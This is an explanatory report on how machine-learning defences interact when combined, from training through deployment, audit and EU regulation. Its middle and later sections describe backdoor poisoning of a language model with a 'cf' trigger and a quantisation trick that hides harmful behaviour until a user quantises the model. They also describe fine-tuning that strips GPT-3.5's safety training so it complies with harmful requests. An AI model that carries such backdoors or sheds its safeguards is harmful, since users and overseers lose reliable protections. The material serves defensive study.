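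Def\Con also does not predict accuracy on ordinary inputs. It needs almost no resources to use, so it is a reasonable way to choose which combinations to test first. The company still has to run the tests, as Sharma and colleagues did for about 700 combinations.

### Training for several goals at once

Developers can also avoid some conflicts by writing both defences into one training objective. For adversarial training and group fairness, the objective might be

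min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ × (gap between groups)

The first part is ordinary adversarial training, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises unequal treatment. Robustness and fairness conflict. According to research that Duddu and colleagues review, adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, while a fairness penalty brings it closer to some of them. A joint objective lets the developer choose a compromise but does not remove the conflict. Several methods give more weight to records from minority groups, so that the model is also robust for those groups.

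Other methods change the training steps. For example, a program can combine DP-SGD with randomised smoothing by averaging the gradients of several noisy copies of each photograph before clipping the result. Each photograph still contributes one gradient of limited length, so the extra copies use no additional privacy budget. To combine privacy with fairness, one method measures the gap between groups on public data, which also uses no more of the budget. However, Duddu and colleagues cite proofs that no two-label classifier can be both private and fair and still have high utility.

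Meng and colleagues used a similar idea for finished language models. While training the later defence, they penalised changes to the model's internal activity that would reverse the earlier one. In six conflicting combinations, the penalty reduced the damage to the earlier protection, and the later defence still worked. They chose the six from cases whose internal changes they had already analysed, so the penalty may work less well on other combinations.

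Duddu and colleagues found no earlier work that combined more than two defences. Each additional goal in a joint objective needs a weight, and the goals conflict with one another and with accuracy. Trying four values for each weight takes four training runs for one weight, 16 for two and 64 for three, before any repeats with other random seeds. Many published objectives also work only for one pair of defences or for simple models. For example, a method that adds noise directly to the objective works for logistic regression but not for neural networks. Most fingerprints and explanations cannot be added to an objective, because they do not change how the model trains.

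The company could use a joint method for adversarial training and DP-SGD, the one pair it cannot separate by stage, and use Def\Con to screen the rest. Developers have adapted adversarial training to DP-SGD without breaking its privacy guarantee, but researchers have found that combining the two makes a model do worse on new data. Near-duplicate photographs and rare conditions could make that loss larger for the company than it was on standard datasets, so the company should compare the joint model's accuracy with that of each defence alone before dropping either.

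## Measuring defences in combination

Only an experiment shows how a set of defences behaves in a particular model. The experiment needs careful planning, because random variation between training runs can look like a conflict between defences.

### Planning the tests

Suppose the skin-condition company is considering these options:

| Stage | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | nothing; an outlier filter; a watermark; the filter, then the watermark; the watermark, then the filter | 5 |
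| During training | ordinary training; adversarial training; DP-SGD | 3 |
| After training | nothing; pruning | 2 |
| In deployment | nothing; a fingerprint check | 2 |

Choosing one option from each row gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 pipelines. The company has to train only 5 × 3 = 15 models, because pruning starts from a trained model and a fingerprint check only queries one. If ordinary training takes one hour, adversarial training nine and DP-SGD two, training the 15 models takes 60 hours, while training a new model for every pipeline would take 240. Landseer, Sharma and colleagues' framework, reuses work automatically. It computes an identifier for each step from the tool, settings and input files, and uses the stored output if it has already run an identical step.

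The company also has to plan the attacks. To test the filter and pruning, it needs training data containing known poisoned photographs. It also needs clean data to see how these defences affect an unpoisoned model, which doubles the number of models to 30. The planted trigger should have a different pattern and label from the watermark, or the company can't tell which of the two a defence removed. Membership inference tests take the most computation. The test by Aerni and colleagues uses 64 models per defence, which would mean 960 models for the 15 training set-ups, so the company should run it only on the two or three best pipelines.

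The company can measure what a defence contributes by comparing each pipeline with the same pipeline without that defence. The 60 pipelines allow 172 such comparisons, of which 112 are between separately trained models. Suppose accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, and the company flags any difference above two points. With one run per model, about 16% of the 112 comparisons would be flagged by chance, or 18 false alarms for accuracy alone. With five runs per model, the expected number falls to about 0.2.

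Some measures vary far more than accuracy. When Duddu and colleagues fine-tuned their face classifier to remove a backdoor, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 38 points. The company should therefore first train the undefended model several times and set a separate threshold for each measure.

### How Landseer traces a conflict

Landseer applies the same kind of comparison to every pipeline it runs:

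1. It picks one tool, such as pruning, and finds every pipeline that contains it.
2. It compares each of these with the same pipeline without pruning, on accuracy and on the score of every other defence.
3. It ignores changes below 2%, labels changes between 2% and 5% moderate, and labels larger changes severe. Improvements count as well as losses.
4. If a pipeline shows a change, Landseer removes one of the other tools and repeats the comparison. It continues until it finds the smallest combination that still shows a change.
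5. It labels the result. Pairwise interference needs exactly two tools, ordering interference appears only in one order, and global interference appears whenever the tool is present.

Suppose a pipeline uses a filter, a watermark, adversarial training and pruning, and its watermark score is 40% with pruning and 95% without it. If the gap remains after removing the filter and then adversarial training, the cause is the interaction between the watermark and pruning.

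The published pseudocode checks only whether a smaller combination shows some change, not whether it shows the same change. If pruning alone lowers accuracy by 3%, the search could attribute everything to pruning and never report the damage to the watermark. The company can avoid this by tracing each measure separately.

### Agreement with earlier work

Sharma and colleagues ran more than 700 combinations of 11 tools on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image network. They compared 15 pairs with earlier research.

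| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Conflict in Landseer and in earlier work | adversarial training with pruning; watermark with adversarial training; watermark with pruning; adversarial training with differential privacy in deployment; DP-SGD with input cleaning |
| Conflict in Landseer, while earlier studies disagree | adversarial training with a fingerprint |
| Conflict in Landseer only | adversarial training with explanations; DP-SGD with a fingerprint |
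| Compatible in Landseer and in earlier work | pruning with a fingerprint; pruning with explanations; a fingerprint with explanations; watermark with explanations; outlier filter with DP-SGD; DP-SGD with explanations; DP-SGD with pruning |

Landseer therefore agrees with at least one earlier study on 13 pairs, of which six conflict and seven are compatible. The paper's text also gives a total of 13 but divides it into eight conflicting and seven compatible pairs, which are the counts for all 15 pairs.

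Some of the agreement between studies means little. For example, a fingerprint and an explanation can hardly conflict, because neither changes the model. In other cases, the studies agree that two defences conflict but disagree about which one is weakened. Sharma and colleagues say the watermark conflicts with adversarial training because the watermark is lost, but in the experiments by Szyller and Asokan that they cite, the backdoor watermark survived and robustness fell.

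### The contradictions

Both disputed results on fingerprints involve dataset inference. Szyller and Asokan found that it worked alongside adversarial training and DP-SGD. Sharma and colleagues point out that this earlier study did not report how the fingerprint affected robustness or privacy. But dataset inference only measures a finished model, so it cannot have reduced either, and any conflict must come from the other defence weakening the fingerprint.

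That would be surprising for DP-SGD, because Szyller and Asokan trained with ε = 3, while Landseer used ε = 50, which allows each record much more influence and should preserve more of the traces that dataset inference relies on. The choice of threshold may explain some of the disagreement, since a fall of a few per cent in a fingerprint's confidence score counts as interference in Landseer even if the fingerprint still identifies a copy.

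Landseer's result on explanations is more plausible. Duddu and colleagues had found adversarial training and explanations compatible, but they used a different explanation method, other datasets and a simpler network for the clothing images. Their explanations also became much less accurate on clothing when they added both adversarial training and DAWN. DAWN does not alter the model, so adversarial training is the more likely cause. Landseer's evidence is weakened by its table of metrics, which marks a higher explanation error as better. This is probably a slip, but it leaves the direction of the change uncertain.

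### Stage and order

Sharma and colleagues also found that a family of defences can conflict at one stage and not at another.

| Goal | Version that conflicted | Version that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Removing poison, with adversarial training | pruning after training | outlier filter before training |
| Removing poison, with a watermark | pruning after training | outlier filter before training |
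| Resisting altered inputs, with a fingerprint | adversarial training | input-cleaning network added after training |

Each row changes the technique as well as the stage, so the results do not show that the stage made the difference.

The watermark's compatibility with the filter may even be bad news. The watermark is a BadNets backdoor on a tenth of the images, and the filter is configured on the assumption that a tenth of the data is suspicious. A filter that recognised these images would have removed the watermark, so an attacker's backdoor of the same kind would probably survive too. A developer who sees only the word "compatible" could miss this.

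The order of the filter and the watermark made no difference when the company's two data-stage tools were the only ones in the pipeline. When pruning or adversarial training followed, filtering first gave better results overall. This may be because a filter applied second discards some of the marked images, which weakens the watermark and makes it less likely to survive later steps. Filtering first is the sensible default anyway, because watermarking adds outliers to the data.

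### How far to trust the 95% figure

Sharma and colleagues report interference in more than 95% of combinations of tools applied before or during training, and suggest that later defences may be easier to combine. Because the figure includes improvements, it is not a failure rate. It may also include the drop in accuracy that a defence causes on its own, since accuracy is one of the measures and adversarial training lowers it whatever else is in the pipeline. With several measures per pipeline, at least one is likely to change by 2%.

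The 2% threshold is also narrow, tighter than the 3% the same researchers allowed when they reran published code. Landseer can repeat a pipeline with different seeds, but the published results include no standard deviations.

Two results suggest that some of the changes are noise or errors. In a pipeline with five other tools, robust accuracy improved greatly after a fingerprint or an explanation method was added, although neither tool changes the classifier. The outlier filter's score also improved greatly when adversarial training followed it. If that score measures how well the filter separated unusual images from ordinary ones, later training cannot have affected it. The company can check for this by adding a dummy defence that does nothing and seeing how much the measurements still change.

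Other limits concern what the experiments covered:

- All the results come from one dataset and one small network.
- At ε = 50, the privacy guarantee rules out almost nothing. The description of the set-up also suggests that the network still normalised each image using its batch, in which case even that guarantee would not hold.
- The researchers did not tune the defences to work together, and some conflicts may come from their different optimisers.
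- The paper gives separate results for only 27 of the combinations, as a yes or no or as a symbol for the size of the change, so a developer cannot read off how much protection is lost.

The most serious limit is probably that Landseer's attacks are not designed for the combination, because it takes each attacker's goals and abilities from the defence's own paper. Adversarial training and an input-cleaning network together gave much better robustness than either alone, but an attack that ignores the cleaning network would produce the same result. Before relying on two layers, the company should attack both at once by searching for input changes that survive the cleaning and still fool the classifier.

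### One defence against another risk

Before adding a defence against a second risk, a developer can check whether the existing defence already covers it. Amulet, the library by Waheed and colleagues, supports such tests. Its largest experiment measured whether DP-SGD protects a language model against poisoning. The researchers adapted the three-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B to classify short passages from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training records and gave those records the attacker's label. They trained each version five times.

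| Poisoned records | Attack success, undefended | With DP-SGD, ε = 1 | With DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor created by 67 poisoned records but had almost no effect on the one created by 3,367. Testing only one of these amounts would have made DP-SGD look either excellent or useless as a poisoning defence. DP-SGD also lowered accuracy from about 96% to 88–90% at ε = 1 and to about 94% at ε = 8.

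Repeating runs mattered most when the attack was barely strong enough to work. In a separate set of runs with six poisoned records and no defence, the attack success rate ranged from 2.1% to 33.9% depending on the seed.

ONION, a defence designed for text triggers, did better. It deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context, both from the training data and from users' inputs. It reduced attack success to between 6.8% and 8.3% at every level of poisoning and lowered accuracy by about two points. The remaining successes are probably ordinary classifier errors, because ONION removed the trigger every time. But "cf" is an easy trigger to detect, and ONION would probably do worse against the ordinary file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers.

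### Why the protection runs out

The definition of differential privacy concerns one record, but a developer can apply it repeatedly to get a limit for a group. Let D₀ be the clean dataset, D₁ the same dataset with one poisoned record, and D_k the dataset with k of them. Each differs from the previous one by a single record, so, leaving δ aside,

Pr[M(D_k) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D_{k−1}) ∈ O] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ O]

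Under group privacy, the differential privacy guarantee weakens with each additional poisoned record. Suppose 1% of training runs on clean data produce a model that obeys the attacker's trigger. With ε = 1, one poisoned record can raise this to at most 2.7%, and four can raise it to at most 55%. With five, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the attacker. With ε = 8, the limit exceeds 100% after one record.

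Waheed and colleagues attribute their results to this property. It explains why protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows, but not the amount of protection they measured. DP-SGD suppressed the backdoor from 67 poisoned records, far more than the guarantee covers.

The extra protection probably comes from DP-SGD clipping each record's gradient and adding noise. Suppose each batch has 1,000 records, the clipping length is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With 67 poisoned records in the dataset, an average batch contains one, and its pull on the model is about as strong as the noise. With 3,367, an average batch contains 50. Clipping limits each record's gradient but not their sum. Because the poisoned records are all designed to train the same association into the model, their gradients point in similar directions and can add up to a pull of as much as 50, which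 the noise cannot hide.

The company can make such an attack harder by treating each customer's photographs as one unit of privacy. An attacker then needs many accounts, because uploading more photographs does not increase an account's maximum influence. Checks on new accounts would therefore support DP-SGD.

Earlier studies of DP-SGD and poisoning used simpler models or small networks and had mixed results. Waheed and colleagues cite one in which private models were sometimes easier to poison than ordinary ones, and another in which clipping alone protected against poisoning, at values of ε too large to guarantee anything.

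### Amulet's other tests

In another experiment, Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer a person's race or sex from a model's answers. On census records, the attacker's accuracy rose by about two points for each attribute. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to as much as 72.4%, but with standard errors of about three to four points, while accuracy for sex fell slightly. At the setting where race was easiest to infer, the defended face classifier was only 33% accurate under attack, so it was not very robust. The researchers considered the results inconclusive.

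They also tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy, measuring how often the copy gave the same answer as the original. They concluded that it may, because agreement often rose as they trained against larger changes to the inputs. This experiment did not include copies of undefended models, but their outlier-removal experiment did, and the table combines results from both experiments.

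| Dataset | Undefended original | Adversarial training, smallest changes | Adversarial training, largest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Clothing | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Faces | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

Adversarial training against small changes produced models that were no easier to copy than undefended ones. With training against the largest changes, copies agreed with the original model clearly more often only for clothing and faces. The face classifier's accuracy had fallen to 66% at that setting, so it may have given nearly every photograph the same label, which is easy to copy. The two experiments did not have identical baselines, so small differences mean little.

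Removing outliers did not protect against copying either. On CIFAR-10, discarding 40% of the training records lowered the original model's accuracy from 83.7% to 70.5%, but a copy still agreed with the original on 83.6% of images, compared with 86.5% before.

Amulet cannot yet test two defences together if both act during training. A developer who wants to combine adversarial training with DP-SGD has to write the joint training procedure first.

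### Order in language models

Developers of language models often add defences one after another, because new requirements appear after release. For example, a developer who has already trained a model to refuse harmful requests may later have to make it forget somebody's data. Meng and colleagues measured how much of the first defence's benefit the second one undoes:

share undone = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (original risk − risk after the first)

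A value of 0.5 means the second defence reversed half of the first one's improvement, and a negative value means it reduced the first risk further.

If the second defence worked, the researchers counted a conflict whenever it undid any of the first defence's benefit. In 19 of their 57 conflicts, it undid less than 5% of that benefit. They trained each combination only once, so these 19 could easily be noise. The other 38 depend strongly on which kind of defence came first.

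| First defence | Combinations | All conflicts | Conflicts that undid at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 48 | 30 | 23 |
| Safety | 48 | 18 | 13 |
| Privacy | 48 | 9 | 2 |

The clearest pattern involves continuous adversarial training, a safety defence that trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when somebody alters the numbers that represent the prompt's words. When it was applied after either of the two fairness defences, it undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in all 12 combinations. When the fairness defences were applied second, they undid at least 5% of the safety gain in only three of 12 combinations. The loss of fairness appeared in six models, so chance is an unlikely explanation even without repeated runs.

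A developer who needs both could therefore start by testing the safety defence first and the fairness defence second. The privacy defences in this study made models forget selected text and were the least affected by later changes. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Privacy and robustness in federated learning

Suppose 20 hospitals train a shared classifier without pooling their photographs. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends model updates to a server, which combines them. The server could learn about patients from these updates, so each hospital adds noise before sending them. A hostile hospital could also send harmful updates, so the server uses a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging. The noise makes this trimming less effective.

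*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small simulation. It used invented records and 20 participants, five of which reversed and doubled their updates. The F1 score in the table is for the smaller class of records.

| Defences | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Noise | 66.3% | 0.024 |
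| Trimmed mean | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Noise and trimmed mean | 65.1% | 0.119 |
| None, and no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |

About 70% of the records belonged to one class, so a model that always chose that class would have been about 70% accurate. The F1 score is therefore more useful here than accuracy. Adding noise reduced the trimmed mean's F1 score by about 70%.

The noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.6. If honest participants want to raise a parameter by about 0.1, the attackers propose −0.2. Without noise, −0.2 is clearly the lowest value, so the server drops it. With noise, honest proposals commonly range from about −1 to 1, and −0.2 falls in the middle.

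Even this much noise provided little privacy. Nayak's approximate formula gives an ε of about 9, but it assumes that each participant has a one in 20 chance of taking part in each round. All 20 participants took part in every round, and without that assumption the formula gives an ε of about 186.

Theory confirms that the two defences interact. Earlier research had proved that noise and hostile participants together make it harder to fit the training data than either does alone. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, examined the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. For simple (convex) models, their upper limit on this gap is proportional to

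1 / ((n − f) × m) + √κ + √κ × (σ / C) × √(1 + d / (n − f))

There are n participants, of which f are hostile, and each honest one has m records. κ measures how far the output of the server's rule can be from the honest average, and is zero if nobody is hostile. σ is the strength of the noise, C is the limit on a gradient's length and d is the number of parameters. The last term is zero if there is no noise or no hostile participant, so it measures the interaction. It also grows with the size of the model. For 15 honest hospitals and 270,000 parameters, the final square root is about 134.

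With weak privacy, more noise therefore widens the gap. Boudou and colleagues prove that the effect reverses when privacy is strong. Hostile participants do the most damage when they can tell whether a particular record is in an honest participant's data. Once the noise is strong enough to prevent that, adding more narrows the gap. A narrow gap does not make the model accurate, however, because noise still makes the training data harder to fit, and a model that learns nothing performs equally badly on old and new photographs.

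Patients differ between real hospitals, which adds a further difficulty. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, that robust averaging works best when honest updates resemble one another. A children's hospital, or one whose patients mostly have dark skin, may send updates that look malicious, and a trimmed mean would discard part of its contribution. Averaging updates in small groups before applying the robust rule reduces this effect but does not remove it.

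Simulations that divide the data evenly between participants miss this problem. Dang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they divided the data and how performance differs between participants, along with the attack success rate and the privacy budget. For the hospitals, this means testing the shared classifier on each hospital's patients, with and without each defence.

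## Keeping defences working after release and documenting them

The skin-condition company's tests cover one version of its classifier. After release, the company will retrain the classifier on new photographs and perhaps compress it to cut costs, and researchers will publish new attacks.

### What each change can undo

| Change | Defences at risk | What usually survives | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
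| Retraining on new uploads | Poisoning defences, robustness, fairness, registered fingerprints | Privacy, with a larger total ε | Backdoor tests, attacks, accuracy by group, registration |
| Fine-tuning on public data | Robustness, watermarks, safety training | Differential privacy | Attacks on the new version, watermark check |
| Pruning | Robustness, watermarks, accuracy for small groups | Differential privacy | The same tests, and accuracy by group |
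| Quantisation (storing parameters with fewer digits) | Smoothing certificates, fingerprints near the decision boundary | Differential privacy | Certificates, and all tests of behaviour |
| A newly published attack | Filters, and any protection known only from tests | Differential privacy, valid certificates | The new attack, adapted to the defence |
| Customers obtain the parameters | Filters, query limits, output watermarks | Differential privacy, some model watermarks | Safeguards after deliberate fine-tuning |

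Differential privacy is the most durable defence, because changing the finished model cannot weaken the guarantee unless the change uses the private training data again. Most other defences are patterns in the model's parameters, and further training can erase those patterns if it does not reinforce them.

Later changes to a model can weaken its protections by an amount that is hard to predict. Pruning undid much of the robustness of Duddu and colleagues' classifiers, and later safety training reversed part of the fairness gain in Meng and colleagues' language models. Yet Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor survived repeated fine-tuning on clean data. A company can't count on fine-tuning to keep a protection or to remove a backdoor.

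Each new version of a classifier should also be tested with adversarial images generated against that version. Images prepared on one network fool another less often, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests of TRADES, so reusing images saved from the old version could overstate the new one's robustness.

Quantisation rounds each parameter, so 0.237 becomes 0.2 if the stored values are 0.1 apart. Most answers stay the same, but images close to a decision boundary, such as IPGuard's fingerprints, can switch label. Smoothing certificates also change. Suppose that, with noise of σ = 0.5, the original classifier chooses the top label 90% of the time and the quantised one chooses it 80% of the time, with the rest going to one other label. The certified radius then falls from 0.64 to 0.42.

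An attacker can exploit the rounding in quantisation. Rounding to one decimal place, for example, turns every value between 0.15 and 0.25 into 0.2. The attacker can therefore train a harmful model, note the interval in which each parameter lies, and retrain the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every parameter inside its interval. The published model passes its tests, but the harmful behaviour returns when a user quantises it. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this with language models in 2024. A company that downloads a model should test the version it will run.

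Changing a setting is sometimes enough to lose a defence. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the default temperature (which controls how random the word choice is) or either of two related settings.

### Models that customers can modify

If the company gives hospitals its parameters, the hospitals can make all these changes themselves. Filters, query limits and DAWN's altered answers immediately stop working because they are part of the service, not the model. Output watermarks that the software adds as it picks words, such as SynthID-Text, disappear for the same reason.

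Safety training stays in a model's parameters but is easy to remove. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so users can also remove safety training from a model whose parameters are private if the company sells fine-tuning.

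A publisher therefore has to test what customers could turn the model into. It can fine-tune its own copy within a stated limit, such as 1,000 examples and one day of computing, and then measure the safeguards again. Because the publisher cannot recall the file after release, private training and careful selection of the training data matter more here than safeguards added at the end.

### Watching a running service

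While the classifier stays on the company's servers, routine checks can catch some problems.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of queries and answers | Who sent what, once the company knows what to look for | An attack that needs one ordinary-looking photograph |
| Limits and alerts per account | Bulk copying, many versions of one photograph | Attackers with many accounts or a stolen copy |
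| Tracking the mix of answers | New kinds of customer, a faulty upload page | A backdoor that few people use |
| Doctors' checks on a sample | Large falls in accuracy | Small falls, rare conditions |
| Signed model files | A file that somebody replaced | Poison that entered before signing |

Query limits slow down someone trying to copy a model. At 100 photographs per account per day, collecting 25,000 answers would take 250 days with one account but only five days with 50, so the company also needs alerts for groups of accounts that behave alike. For systems spread over many devices, Dang and colleagues recommend combining rate control with screening for anomalies at the gateways. DeepSeek's V3 model allegedly came from repeated unauthorised queries to OpenAI's models, according to *Towards Secure MLOps*, but a single query of that kind may look harmless.

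Alerts that track the mix of a classifier's answers are poor at detecting rare attacks. Suppose the company receives 10,000 photographs a day and the classifier normally labels 20% of them eczema. Chance alone gives the daily eczema count a standard deviation of 40, so an alert set at three standard deviations would trigger only when the count is at least 120 above normal. Fifty people a day using a trigger that forces the label "eczema" would not set it off. The mix of real customers also varies with the season, so the company would need an even wider threshold.

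Bayram and Ahmed (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, expect the data that a system receives to change over its life, and recommend continuous monitoring and retraining. Measuring any resulting drop in accuracy requires correct diagnoses, which arrive late and cost money. If doctors check the classifier's answers on 200 photographs a month and it is right 90% of the time, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. If only ten of those photographs show dark skin, the standard deviation for that group is more than nine points at the same accuracy. The company should therefore have doctors check extra photographs of dark skin.

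Logs create a privacy risk because they hold customers' photographs, which the training guarantee does not cover. The company could delete images after 30 days but keep each account's daily query counts for a year. Investigators could still use the counts to detect slow attempts to copy the model, but they could no longer see the deleted images.

### Versions, rollback and incidents

To undo a mistake, the company needs the parameters, training records, code, settings and defence software behind every release. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes tools that track all of these except the defence software. It also describes an approval step that combines automated tests with manual review before a model goes live, and the defence tests belong in that step.

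The company should also sign each model file. It computes a short code from the file, signs the code with a secret key, and sets its servers to load only files with a valid signature. Anyone who holds the key can sign a bad model, so the people who train the classifier should not hold it.

Suppose a doctor reports that photographs with a small blue sticker always come back as psoriasis. The company could respond as follows:

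1. Save the logs, the current model and its records before anything overwrites them.
2. Switch to an earlier version, or send photographs to doctors if no earlier version is safe.
3. Search the stored photographs for other stickers and contact the affected customers.
4. Find the uploads that taught the model the trigger, and the first version trained on them.
5. Remove those uploads, retrain, and repeat the tests of every defence.

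If poisoned data was uploaded a year ago and the company has retrained four times since, rolling back one version does not help, because that version was trained on the same data. Rollback also cannot undo a leak of training data, since the attacker keeps what they learned.

### What organisations do in practice

There is little public evidence about everyday practice. Bayram and Ahmed searched one index and found 238 publications from 2021 on trustworthy AI, but only 16 on MLOps, the practice of automating how organisations build, release and monitor models. *Towards Secure MLOps* lists Netflix, Uber, DoorDash and Lush as companies with full MLOps pipelines, but the list does not show which defences they use.

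The survey also summarises a review by Calefato and colleagues that combines academic studies with practitioners' reports. The recurring problems it identifies include unauthorised access, unpatched software, weak monitoring and limited awareness of security. Its long list of recommendations includes adversarial training but consists mostly of ordinary security measures, such as access control and full logging.

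Recorded incidents support that emphasis. In the ShadowRay attacks, weak authentication let intruders seize computing resources and steal data. Somebody hid malicious scripts in shared notebooks on Google Colab, a service for running code online. A single misconfiguration exposed the code repositories of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Adversarial training or a watermark would not have prevented any of these incidents.

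Named deployments give a rough picture of which defences have left the laboratory.

| Family | Public evidence of use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on generated content | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Regular use |
| Filters for chatbots | Developers rely heavily on them | Regular use |
| Filtering of training data | Google's personal-data filters, the Dolma text filters | Regular use, but rarely as a tested defence against poisoning |
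| Differential privacy | US Census statistics, VaultGemma | Regular use for statistics, occasional use for models |
| Adversarial training and certificates | Leaderboards and papers | Mostly research |
| Backdoor removal | Tests on small image datasets | Mostly research |
| Model watermarks and fingerprints | Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a dated registration | Mostly research |

Companies have reasons to keep defences secret, so some of the last three may be more common than this suggests. Mature libraries exist for fairness techniques and explanations, but that is not evidence that companies use them in their products.

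### Documentation and outside audits

Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a short document listing its purpose, training data and test results. A useful entry about a defence gives enough detail for somebody to repeat the test, such as "robust accuracy of 48% under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, on 5,000 test photographs, for the model file with this code". A hospital could not tell from "protected against adversarial attacks" what the company measured or on which version.

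An outside auditor can check such claims, but their access limits what they can conclude. With queries alone, they can measure accuracy for each group on photographs they supply. If the classifier is right on 90 of 100 photographs of dark skin, its true accuracy on such photographs probably lies between about 83% and 94%. To run AutoAttack in full, the auditor needs the model's parameters. To check a privacy claim of ε = 1, they need the training code and records, because a membership inference test can disprove a privacy guarantee but cannot confirm it.

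### Attestation

A regulator may want proof that a model has a certain property without seeing the model or patients' photographs. Duddu's doctoral thesis, *Deployment Concerns in Machine Learning Systems*, compares three ways to provide it. Methods that use machine learning to verify the property are easy to evade, and cryptographic proofs are secure but slow. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a ten-million-parameter network with 16 records per batch. At that rate, proving ten passes through 100,000 photographs, or 62,500 steps, would take about 650 days.

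Duddu's preferred method uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts what runs inside it, even from the computer's own operating system. *Laminator* (2024), a framework by Duddu and colleagues, uses this hardware to produce verifiable model cards. For a robustness claim, the process might run like this:

1. The company loads the classifier, the test photographs and a published test program into the protected area.
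2. The hardware computes a code from the software that it loaded.
3. The program runs the attack and records the robust accuracy, with codes identifying the model and the photographs.
4. The processor signs the record with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The regulator checks the signature, confirms that the program was the published one, and compares the model's code with that of the model in use.

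The *Laminator* prototype uses Intel's SGX, a protected area inside the processor. Large generative models also need graphics chips and far more data. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends attestation to these models with an incremental multiset hash, a code for a collection of records that is the same whatever order they are in. Roughly, the program converts each record into a large number and adds the numbers up. It can then show that training used the declared records, even though training reads them in random order.

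The signature proves only that a certain program produced a certain result, so a test that uses a weak attack or an unrepresentative set of photographs still yields a valid attestation of a misleading number. Each update also needs a new attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers with physical access to a computer placed a device between its processor and memory and extracted secret keys, including keys used to sign attestations. A company that controls its own servers has that kind of access, so a sceptical regulator might want the test to run on somebody else's machine.

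### What European law requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose and mark AI-generated content |
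| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including recruitment, credit and health insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The skin-condition classifier would probably count as a medical device and fall under the 2028 date. If the insurer uses AI to price health policies, that system falls under the 2027 date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

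Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives its main requirements:

- Systems must reach an appropriate level of all three and keep it throughout their life.
- Developers must state accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.
- Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.
- Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned ready-made components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.
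- Developers of systems that keep learning must control feedback loops. The company would have one if doctors relied on its classifier and it then trained on their diagnoses.

In the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, "robustness" is broader than robust accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates failures that attackers cause from those that arise naturally, for example when the population of users changes. Article 15 of the Act requires no particular technique and sets no numerical threshold, so a developer can't tell from the text whether 50% robust accuracy would be enough.

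Older systems come under these duties only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. This exception could discourage companies from improving their systems. For example, a company that released a classifier in 2027 and rebuilt it with adversarial training in 2029 to make it safer might bring it within the Act. The Omnibus is more helpful on fairness because it widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias.

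The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. A developer who follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirement it covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, covers the quality management required by Article 17, so a developer who follows it is not thereby presumed to comply with Article 15.

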